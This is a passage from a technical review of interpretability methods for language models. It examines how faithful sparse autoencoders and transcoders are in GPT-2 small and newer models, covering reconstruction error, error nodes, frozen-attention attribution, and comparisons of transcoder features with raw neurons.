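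### Accuracy of the attention SAEs

Kissane and colleagues report three figures for each of their twelve attention SAEs:

| Layer | Active features per token (L0) | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 97% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 77% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 70% |
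| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 77% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

The last column is based on 30 randomly chosen live features per layer, so a single feature changes the percentage by more than three points. Rough 95% intervals are 42% to 75% for layer 8 and 83% to 99% for layer 0. Those two layers probably differ, but a gap like the one between 77% and 80% is too small to show a real difference.

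SAEs that reconstruct more accurately do not always have more interpretable features. The layer 1 SAE has the second-lowest loss recovered, yet 26 of its 30 sampled features made sense to a reader. The layer 11 SAE has a much higher loss recovered, but only 19 of its sampled features made sense.

The loss figures make the reconstructions look better than they are because the baseline is so severe. At layer 8, 76% recovered means that the reconstruction raises the loss 24% as much as deleting the output of all twelve heads would. The average shortfall across the layers is about 15%. If every layer mattered equally and the increases added up, splicing in all twelve SAEs would raise the loss as much as deleting nearly two of the model's twelve attention layers. That would be more than enough to break a particular behaviour, and performance on the name task did fall when Kissane and colleagues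 spliced in the SAEs for several of its later stages.

Good scores also don't prove that an SAE has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers kept the directions close to their random starting points, and these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

Some of the error arises because the sparsity penalty in these early dictionaries makes activations too weak. Gated SAEs avoid this and, according to Shi and colleagues, need about half as many active features at many sites to reach the same accuracy. Most of that gain comes from better directions, and only a small part comes from correcting the weak activations.

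### Replacing one MLP and replacing all twelve

For transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues plot the loss on GPT-2 small against L0, replacing one MLP at a time. Replacing a single layer is not a very demanding test, however. In a forum post that preceded the paper, *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), they note that GPT-2 small does not get much worse even when MLP8 is replaced with its average output. They suspect that this is because OpenAI trained the model with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and may encourage backup circuits. If replacing MLP8 with a constant raises the loss only slightly, a low loss with a transcoder is weak evidence that the transcoder has captured what MLP8 computes.

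*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason. The output of one attention layer or MLP is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in that output changes the input to later layers only slightly. In Google's Gemma 2 models, SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on single attention layers or MLPs did, although all three kinds left a similar fraction of the variance unexplained.

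Replacing every MLP at once is a harder test. The forum post gives these average losses on web text:

| Version of GPT-2 small | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.59 | – |
| Transcoders replace MLPs 1 to 10 | 4.06 | 0.47 |
| Transcoders replace all twelve MLPs | 4.23 | 0.64 |

Loss is logarithmic, so an increase of 0.64 means the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls by about 47%. With the first and last MLPs left intact, it falls by 37%. The researchers describe this as decent fidelity. It is good for a model with all its MLPs replaced by sparse approximations, but the drop is large enough that many predictions must change.

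Layers 0 and 11 account for 0.17 of the increase, more than a quarter of the total, and their transcoders also had larger squared errors than the others. The researchers suggest that MLP0 may work as an extension of the token embeddings. Most of the weight-based interpretations start from the de-embeddings of layer 0 features, so they depend most on one of the least accurate transcoders.

### How errors build up

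To see what happens when several layers are replaced, leave out attention and follow a single token. Let $x_l$ be the residual stream before the MLP of layer $l$ in the intact model, and $\tilde{x}_l$ the same vector in the model with transcoders. If $\delta_l = \tilde{x}_l - x_l$ is the accumulated error, then

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + \left[\mathrm{TC}_l(\tilde{x}_l)-\mathrm{MLP}_l(\tilde{x}_l)\right] + \left[\mathrm{MLP}_l(\tilde{x}_l)-\mathrm{MLP}_l(x_l)\right]$$

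The first term is the error from earlier layers, which stays in the residual stream because nothing overwrites it. The first bracket is the new transcoder's own error. It may be larger than in a single-layer test, because the transcoder was trained on the intact model's activations and now receives slightly different ones. The second bracket is the change in output that even a perfect copy of the MLP would produce when given the wrong input. This change can enlarge the error or partly cancel it.

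If twelve layers each added an error of the same length, the total would be about 3.5 times as long as a single error if their directions were unrelated, and 12 times as long if they all pointed the same way. It is unclear from the figure of 0.64 which case is closer to the truth, because Dunefsky and colleagues do not give the twelve single-layer increases for comparison.

The effect on one feature can be much larger than the average loss suggests, as it was for the citation and "caught" features in the blind studies.

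### Error nodes

Attribution on a single prompt avoids this build-up, because each dictionary reads the original model's activations. To see what an error node then contributes, suppose that an MLP's true output is $y$, its reconstruction is $\hat{y}$, and a later feature has the encoder vector $e$. With $z_i$ for the activations of the transcoder's features and $d_i$ for their decoder vectors, the MLP's contribution to the later feature is

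$$e\cdot y = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot e) + b_{dec}\cdot e + (y-\hat{y})\cdot e$$

The last term is the attribution of the error node. Including it makes the sum exact however poor the transcoder is.

This term can be large even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose $y$ has length 10 and the error has length 3 and is perpendicular to the reconstruction. The transcoder then captures 91% of the squared length of $y$. But if a later feature's encoder vector points along the error, everything this MLP contributes to that feature comes through the error node.

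Dunefsky and colleagues take the idea of error nodes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Their error nodes also include the paths that the greedy search dropped, so a large one can mean that the transcoder is inaccurate or that the search stopped too early. Ameisen and colleagues' error nodes contain only what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, which makes them easier to interpret.

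Deleting the error nodes, as Ge and colleagues do, makes a circuit easier to read, but the test with twelve transcoders gives some idea of the effect of deleting them. Running the model on the transcoders' outputs in effect removes every MLP's error and lets the later layers respond. This raised the loss by 0.64 and lowered the citation feature's activation, which shows that the errors contain information that the rest of GPT-2 small uses.

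Removing the reconstruction error may affect a particular circuit much less than it affects the model on average. When Kissane and colleagues removed the error of the layer 5 attention SAE at the second "John", performance on the name task changed comparatively little. The average error therefore can't be used to determine whether the error nodes in a given graph are safe to ignore. Removing those nodes and measuring the behaviour again tests this directly.

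### What the error contains

Some of the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned. Lieberum and colleagues cite evidence that wider SAEs capture features that narrower ones miss completely. A dictionary can also miss a feature when one attribute hides another, as the answer hid the repeated name in the queries of head 10.0. Making the dictionary wider reduces the error, but some of the added features may only be more specialised versions of existing ones.

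Other parts of the error hardly matter. Squared error gives the most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and the model may make little use of that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a standard SAE that had 593 features near one such direction. Replacing the activation along this direction with values from other texts barely changed the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions and its later activations had only two features near this direction.

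With this method, called end-to-end training, loss increased less than 45% as much as with standard training at the same L0. But when researchers trained only on the predictions, the features differed from one random start to the next, and the later layers performed different computations than in the original model. A dictionary can therefore preserve the model's predictions while misrepresenting how the model computes them, which is a serious fault in a tool for tracing circuits.

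Better features can come with slightly worse reconstruction. In large SAEs, a specialised feature can take over some of the cases that a general feature should cover, a problem called absorption. Shi and colleagues report that a Matryoshka SAE, which uses nested dictionaries, reduced absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 on a test with first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, but explained two percentage points less of the variance.

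The error also varies with a token's position and the kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues measured reconstruction error by position in the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It was close to zero at the start of a text and rose quickly over the first few tokens. For attention SAEs, it kept rising until about the hundredth token, while for MLP SAEs it peaked around the tenth and then fell slightly. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, an average over long passages overstates the error of attention SAEs on a 14-token name prompt and may slightly understate that of MLP dictionaries. Among the kinds of text tested, splicing in an SAE did the least harm on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on multilingual records of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs were trained on mainly English text.

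### Transcoders compared with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues were surprised to find that transcoders matched or beat SAEs trained on the MLP's output in GPT-2 small. They found the same in two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and the gap in loss at a given sparsity seemed to grow with model size.

Transcoder and SAE features were about equally readable when one person examined 50 of each from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled together without labels. The two dictionaries had nearly the same sparsity and loss. The SAE was trained on the MLP's input, because transcoder features read from there.

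| | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable, and tied to a token whatever the context | 6 | 16 |

The first three rows show no clear difference, but the last leaves 35 transcoder features with a context-dependent pattern, compared with 22 for the SAE. This difference may be useful for tracing circuits, where single-token features explain little beyond the first layers, but the counts come from one layer and one reader.

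Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible reasons why transcoders did worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B:

1. Transcoders may not cope as well with larger or more modern models. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, which multiply the output of each neuron by a second learned signal, and GPT-2 does not.
2. Lieberum and colleagues used the JumpReLU function in both kinds of dictionary, and it may help SAEs more.
3. One of the two teams may have made a mistake in its code.
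4. Other training details may have favoured SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and did nothing to revive dead features, unlike much of the SAE research of the time.

Model size alone looks like a weak explanation, because the transcoders' advantage grew with size up to 1.4 billion parameters. The gated MLPs are a more plausible explanation, since a transcoder has to approximate the products they compute with a single layer of simple units, while an SAE only has to reconstruct the output it is given.

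Tuning could also explain much of the disagreement. Dunefsky and colleagues chose their learning rate by testing transcoders and then used it for SAEs, though they acknowledge it may not have been optimal for them. Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders with the recipe they had developed for SAEs, with two small changes. Each comparison therefore favoured the method that performed better. Training both kinds on both models, with separate tuning for each, would show how much of the difference remains.

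For tracing circuits, removing the neurons between features may justify a somewhat higher loss. Dunefsky and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether the two kinds of dictionary miss the same information.

### What fixed attention weights hide

An earlier feature can affect a head by changing where the head attends, but a graph with fixed attention weights omits this effect. More accurate dictionaries would not solve this problem. Dunefsky and colleagues defend fixing the weights by pointing out that the OV circuit alone is very informative.

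The size of the omission follows from the chain rule. Suppose a head gives source token $s$ the attention weight $a_s$, and let $c_s$ be the amount that $s$ would add to some later feature or logit with all the attention on it. The head's actual contribution is the weighted average $\bar{c} = \sum_s a_s c_s$. If $q_s$ is the attention score of $s$ before the softmax, which turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, then a small change in an earlier feature's activation $z$ has the effect

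$$\frac{d\bar{c}}{dz} = \sum_s a_s\,\frac{\partial c_s}{\partial z} + \sum_s a_s\,(c_s-\bar{c})\,\frac{\partial q_s}{\partial z}$$

Fixing the attention weights removes the second sum. This does no harm if all the attended tokens would contribute the same amount, because then it doesn't matter which one the head attends to. The second sum is also small when nearly all the attention already goes to one token. It is largest when attention is split between tokens that would have very different effects.

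The name task is such a case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover attends only to "Mary" and "John". Full attention to "Mary" would add 4 to the logit of "Mary", and full attention to "John" would add nothing. The two names start with equal attention scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5 and the head adds 2. If a feature at the final token then lowers the attention score of "John" by 2, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.88 and the head adds 3.5.

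The feature is responsible for 1.5 of that 3.5. But with the attention weights fixed at 0.88 and 0.12, its attribution is zero, and the whole 3.5 is attributed to the information that the head copies from "Mary". The S-inhibition heads affect the answer through these weights, so a graph that starts from the logit of "Mary" cannot show their effect unless someone also traces the attention score.

### Explaining attention with pairs of features

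An attention score depends on two tokens, so it splits into pairs of features. Let $x_t$ and $x_s$ be the rescaled residual streams at the current token and the source token. Writing each as a sum of dictionary features plus an error, and leaving out biases, gives

$$q_{t,s} = \frac{1}{8}\Big(\sum_i z_i d_i + \varepsilon_t\Big)^{T} W_{QK}\,\Big(\sum_j z_j' d_j' + \varepsilon_s\Big)$$

Each pair of features, one at each token, contributes $z_i z_j'\,(d_i^T W_{QK}\, d_j')/8$ to the head's attention score. Here $z_i$ and $z_j'$ are the feature activations at the two tokens, $d_i$ and $d_j'$ are their decoder vectors, $W_{QK}$ is the matrix of the head's QK circuit, and 8 is the square root of the head's dimension, 64. The part in brackets depends only on weights, like the connection between two transcoder features, so a researcher could look for features that match through a given head without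 running a prompt.

Such a list is harder to use than a list of transcoder connections, for several reasons:

- **Size.** Each head has its own set of about 600 million possible pairs, so accidental large weights are as much of a problem as they are between two transcoders.
- **Dependence on the other token.** No feature has a fixed effect on attention. A feature for "Web" at the current token raises the score of an earlier token only if a matching feature is active there.
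- **Competition.** Only differences between scores affect the attention weights. A pair that adds 5 to the score of every source token changes nothing, while one that adds 1 to a single token can matter.
- **Biases.** With biases included, some terms involve only a feature at the source token. Head 1.1 attends to brackets mainly for this reason, and a table of pairs alone would miss it.

Errors also matter more here than in the OV circuit, because the attention score is a product of a query and a key, and both contain errors. Suppose a token's true score is 4 and the other tokens' exponentiated scores sum to 20. The token's attention weight is then 0.73. If the dictionaries capture 80% of the relevant part of each vector, the features account for only 64% of the score, or 2.56. Running the head on the reconstructions would lower the weight to 0.39. This may help explain why head 5.1 attended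 so much less to "urs" in "Dursley" when SAEs reconstructed its queries and keys.

Researchers have nevertheless used pairs to explain individual heads, including name mover 9.9 and induction head 5.1 in GPT-2 small and an induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In each case, they already knew which head and which tokens to study.

These explanations also don't give a complete circuit. After finding the important pairs, a researcher still has to trace what activated each of the two features, and both may depend on earlier heads with their own attention patterns. Dunefsky and colleagues suggest extending transcoders to attention by learning an approximation of the softmax. This replacement would have to account for the competition between tokens, which a sum over pairs leaves out.

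## Whether transcoder features are better units than neurons

The feature-level studies of GPT-2 small assumed that neurons are too polysemantic to be the units of a circuit, but did little to test this. Dunefsky and colleagues compared features with neurons on one task, and MLP10's features did better than its neurons only when fewer than 24 units were kept. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the transcoder study did not clearly evaluate how interpretable the MLP's own neurons are. Later tests on newer models suggest that neurons are better units than the earlier studies assumed.

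### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits of raw neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. Then they measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs. They also ablated the circuit, which should remove the preference.

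Two changes made neurons competitive with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, although the nonlinear function acts on the hidden activations one step before. Using the hidden activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. (Dunefsky and colleagues had already used the hidden neurons of MLP10, so this correction doesn't change their result.) A better attribution method, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed when it computes gradients, removed the remaining difference. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests.

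The comparison was with SAEs trained on MLP outputs, not with transcoders. It shows that neuron circuits can be small, but not that they are as good as transcoder circuits.

A small circuit can also be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Researchers at Anthropic had already found these groups in a different model, using cross-layer transcoders. For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group changed the most likely answer. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

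### Neurons scored as features

Ye and colleagues treated each neuron as a dictionary feature, with its input weights as the encoder and its output weights as the decoder. They then ran neurons, SAEs and transcoders through a standard set of SAE tests. In a sparse version, they kept only the ten most active neurons on each token. One person also read 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from. The results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B include:

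| | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Transcoder | SAE | Neurons of an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Variance explained | 100% | 16% | 64% | 70% | 100% |
| Readable units out of 50 | 14 | 18 | 27 | 15 | – |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer only a limited advantage. The top ten neurons almost match the learned features in the first row, but they explain only 16% of the variance and detect concepts less well than the full set of neurons in an untrained model. The untrained model's high scores also suggest that these tests do not separate good units from bad ones very well.

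The last row favours transcoders more than this conclusion suggests, because the reader could interpret almost twice as many transcoder features as raw neurons. Most of the difference came from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. The counts for broader concepts were similar, at 11 for the transcoder and 8 for the neurons. Features for particular words are still useful for tracing circuits, as the layer 0 features in the blind case studies showed.

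### Features that match a single neuron

If neurons and transcoder features score alike, some of the features might be nearly the same units as neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing weights. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as a single neuron.

All the models they studied have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two quantities:

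$$a_i = \sigma\left(w_{gate}^{i}\cdot x\right)\left(w_{up}^{i}\cdot x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function close to the identity for large positive inputs. When a neuron is strongly active, the first factor is usually positive, while the second can have either sign. So the neuron responds mainly to the direction $w_{up}^{i}+w_{gate}^{i}$ when its activation is positive and to $w_{up}^{i}-w_{gate}^{i}$ when its activation is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

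A transcoder feature matches a neuron if its encoder has a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with one of these two directions, and its decoder has a cosine similarity above the same threshold with that neuron's output vector. Both conditions are needed because a feature's encoder could match one neuron and its decoder another. In most of the transcoders, the matching features form a visible cluster, so the threshold is not entirely arbitrary.

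Neuron features are a small part of a typical dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other features. In one Gemma 3 4B transcoder, they make up 8.9% of the features two thirds of the way through the model but 63.8% of the activations there.

The headline figure is that neuron features account for about half of all activations in late layers, but this share varies a lot between transcoders. With a threshold of 0.7, the share averaged over the second half of each model ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders, and exceeds half in seven. In attribution graphs, neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder tested except one, which has about 38%. In the first third, they make up at most 33%.

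If the neurons themselves are sparse, meaningful units, a good transcoder's features should overlap with them to some extent. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a controlled example, using a model whose MLP output is by construction a sum of a few neurons' vectors. The transcoder features were about 53% closer to the true vectors than SAE features were, measured by average cosine similarity. This result favors transcoders over SAEs, but in such a model one could read the neurons directly.

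### Training the same transcoder twice

A feature that appears with only one random starting point may reflect the training run more than the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, identical except for their random starting points, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature with encoder and decoder similarities to it above 0.7.

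| Design | Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Share of recurring features that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 62% |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 48% |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 | At most 19% |

In the TopK transcoders, making the dictionary about 30 times larger only slightly more than doubled the number of recurring features, so a second run would not find most of the extra features.

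With JumpReLU, more than 50,000 features recurred without matching a neuron, which doesn't fit the claim that neuron features are the only stable part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix but don't explain it. These features could be real combinations of neurons that JumpReLU finds reliably and the other design does not.

The TopK features that match no neuron also stayed close to their random starting directions. Their median encoder similarity to the start was 0.48, compared with almost zero for neuron features. When the researchers started each encoder near a neuron's input direction, 92% of the encoders ended up at least moderately aligned with a neuron, compared with 11% from random starts, and the final reconstruction was about as good. As with SAEs, a low training loss therefore does not show that a transcoder has found the right directions. In the JumpReLU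 transcoder, by contrast, most active features moved well away from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

### Comparing Jacobians

A transcoder can also match an MLP's output without responding to changes in the same way. The Jacobian captures these responses. It is a matrix whose entries say how much each output number changes when one input number changes slightly. For a GPT-2 MLP and its transcoder, the Jacobians at input $x$ are

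$$J_{MLP}(x)=\sum_{n}\varphi'\left(w_{in}^{n}\cdot x\right)\,w_{out}^{n}\left(w_{in}^{n}\right)^{T}$$

$$J_{TC}(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}} f_{dec}^{\,i}\left(f_{enc}^{\,i}\right)^{T}$$

with one term per neuron in the first sum and one per active feature in the second. Tracing a circuit backwards through a transcoder amounts to multiplying by the transpose of $J_{TC}$. If that matrix differs from the MLP's, the trace can lead to inputs that the MLP itself barely responds to.

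Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each of the two matrices as one long vector and measured the cosine similarity between them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was about 0.3. It was the same with only the neuron features, and about 0.05 with all the other features. In late layers, an equal number of the most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder.

This is the most direct evidence that features without a matching neuron may misrepresent the computation. The test favors neurons, though, because the MLP's Jacobian is by definition a sum of neuron terms. It also covers only small changes to the input, and removing a whole feature or swapping a name is a larger change. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the features predict the effects of these larger changes.

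In two cross-layer transcoders, features that write more to later layers matched neurons less closely, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. This fits the worry that these features skip steps, but a feature that correctly merged the work of several layers would not match a single neuron either.

### Better predictions with worse reconstruction

Ameisen and colleagues had reported that neurons do worse than transcoders both at reconstructing MLP outputs and at preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same when they kept only the most active neurons and set the others to zero. They then trained a linear map to correct what remained:

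$$\hat{y}=W_{recon}\,y+b$$

where $y$ is the output of the kept neurons. With this correction, the predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. The reconstruction was still much worse.

Reconstruction error and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose an MLP's output is (10, 1), and the next-token prediction depends only on the second number. A replacement that outputs (10, 0) has an error of only 1% of the squared length but gets the prediction wrong, while one that outputs (0, 1) has an error of 99% and gets it right. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that transcoders use part of their capacity on variation that does not affect the model's behaviour. In support of this, additional corrections to the pruned neurons improved the reconstruction without improving the KL divergence.

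Some of the neurons' advantage may also come from training on the measure used in the test. The researchers trained the linear map on both reconstruction and KL divergence, but they report no such adjustment for the transcoders, which were trained to minimise reconstruction error. Giving the transcoders the same linear map, trained the same way, would show how much of the advantage comes from this training.

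### What transcoders find that neurons miss

Transcoder features have a clear advantage over neurons for rare, specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski found the single unit in an early layer that best detected the phrase. They then checked whether the passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, the passage contained it for 75.6% of the phrases when the unit was a transcoder feature, and for none when it was a neuron.

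This check was necessary because a unit can separate test sentences well without representing the concept. The detectors almost always distinguished the phrases from near misses when they used eight neurons. On 113 broader classification tasks, single neurons did slightly better than single transcoder features in all eight models, but this result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The advantage on phrases also depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with nested dictionaries passed the check on 21.7% of the phrases, while an ordinary TopK transcoder passed on 2.6%.

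Transcoder features are also easier to interpret than neurons at weaker activations. In another test, a language model was given ten passages for each of two units and had to match a new passage to one of them. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the model was given only the strongest examples, but their scores dropped noticeably more when the examples came from the whole range of activations. This matters for circuits because a unit may not be near its maximum activation on the prompt being traced.

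A transcoder can separate a neuron's meanings. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that look or sound like "red" and "ted". A TopK transcoder has features that combine these neurons and whose strongest examples contain only "red". For one such feature, the closest single neuron has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the feature's decoder, and the best four-neuron approximation has 0.85.

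An arithmetic example from Llama 3.1 8B is harder to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the directions the model uses for addition. Removing the 63 that closely match neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. They call those 24 features artefacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the other 63 are gone.

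### What carries over to GPT-2 small

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and did not include GPT-2 even in their appendices. Ye and colleagues tested GPT-2 small with the transcoders from Dunefsky and colleagues, but published those scores only as plots. They did their human reading and their comparison of neuron and transcoder directions only on Gemma-2-2B.

The difference in architecture could affect the result. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs may allow a model to hold more features while keeping its neurons sparse. If so, GPT-2's neurons could be more polysemantic than those in the newer models, and transcoders would be more useful in GPT-2. Nobody has tested this hypothesis on GPT-2 small.

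The pattern across layers suggests that some features in the GPT-2 circuits are more likely than others to be copies of neurons. In the newer models, neuron features are most common in late layers and in circuits near the final token. The greater-than task uses MLP10, the second-to-last MLP, at the final token, so MLP10's year-range features are good candidates for copies. The layer 0 features for surnames and single words are less likely to be copies, because early layers in the newer models had fewer neuron features and transcoders were much better than neurons at detecting short phrases there.

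For MLP10, researchers could check this directly. GPT-2's neurons are simpler to match than gated ones because each reads a single direction, and its activation is never strongly negative. The test would have four steps:

1. Compare the encoder and decoder of each MLP10 feature with the input and output vectors of all 3,072 neurons. If the directions were random, the best match for an encoder would have a similarity of only about 0.13, so values above 0.6 would be easy to recognise.
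2. Retrain the transcoder from several random starts and check whether the year-range features and the harmful feature tc10[5315] return.
3. Compare the Jacobians of MLP10 and the transcoder on date prompts, with and without the features that match neurons.
4. Repeat the top-k comparison with average activations in place of zeros and the same trained linear correction for both kinds of unit. Choose the units on one set of sentences and test them on others, measuring cutoff sharpness as well as the probability difference.

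If the year-range features match single neurons, the transcoder has mainly made it easier to find and label neurons already in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues described. If the features are combinations of neurons that reappear in every training run and still do better in the fourth step, they are better units for this task. Features that neither match a neuron nor reappear after retraining would be weak evidence about how MLP10 compares years, even if their ranges are easy to read.
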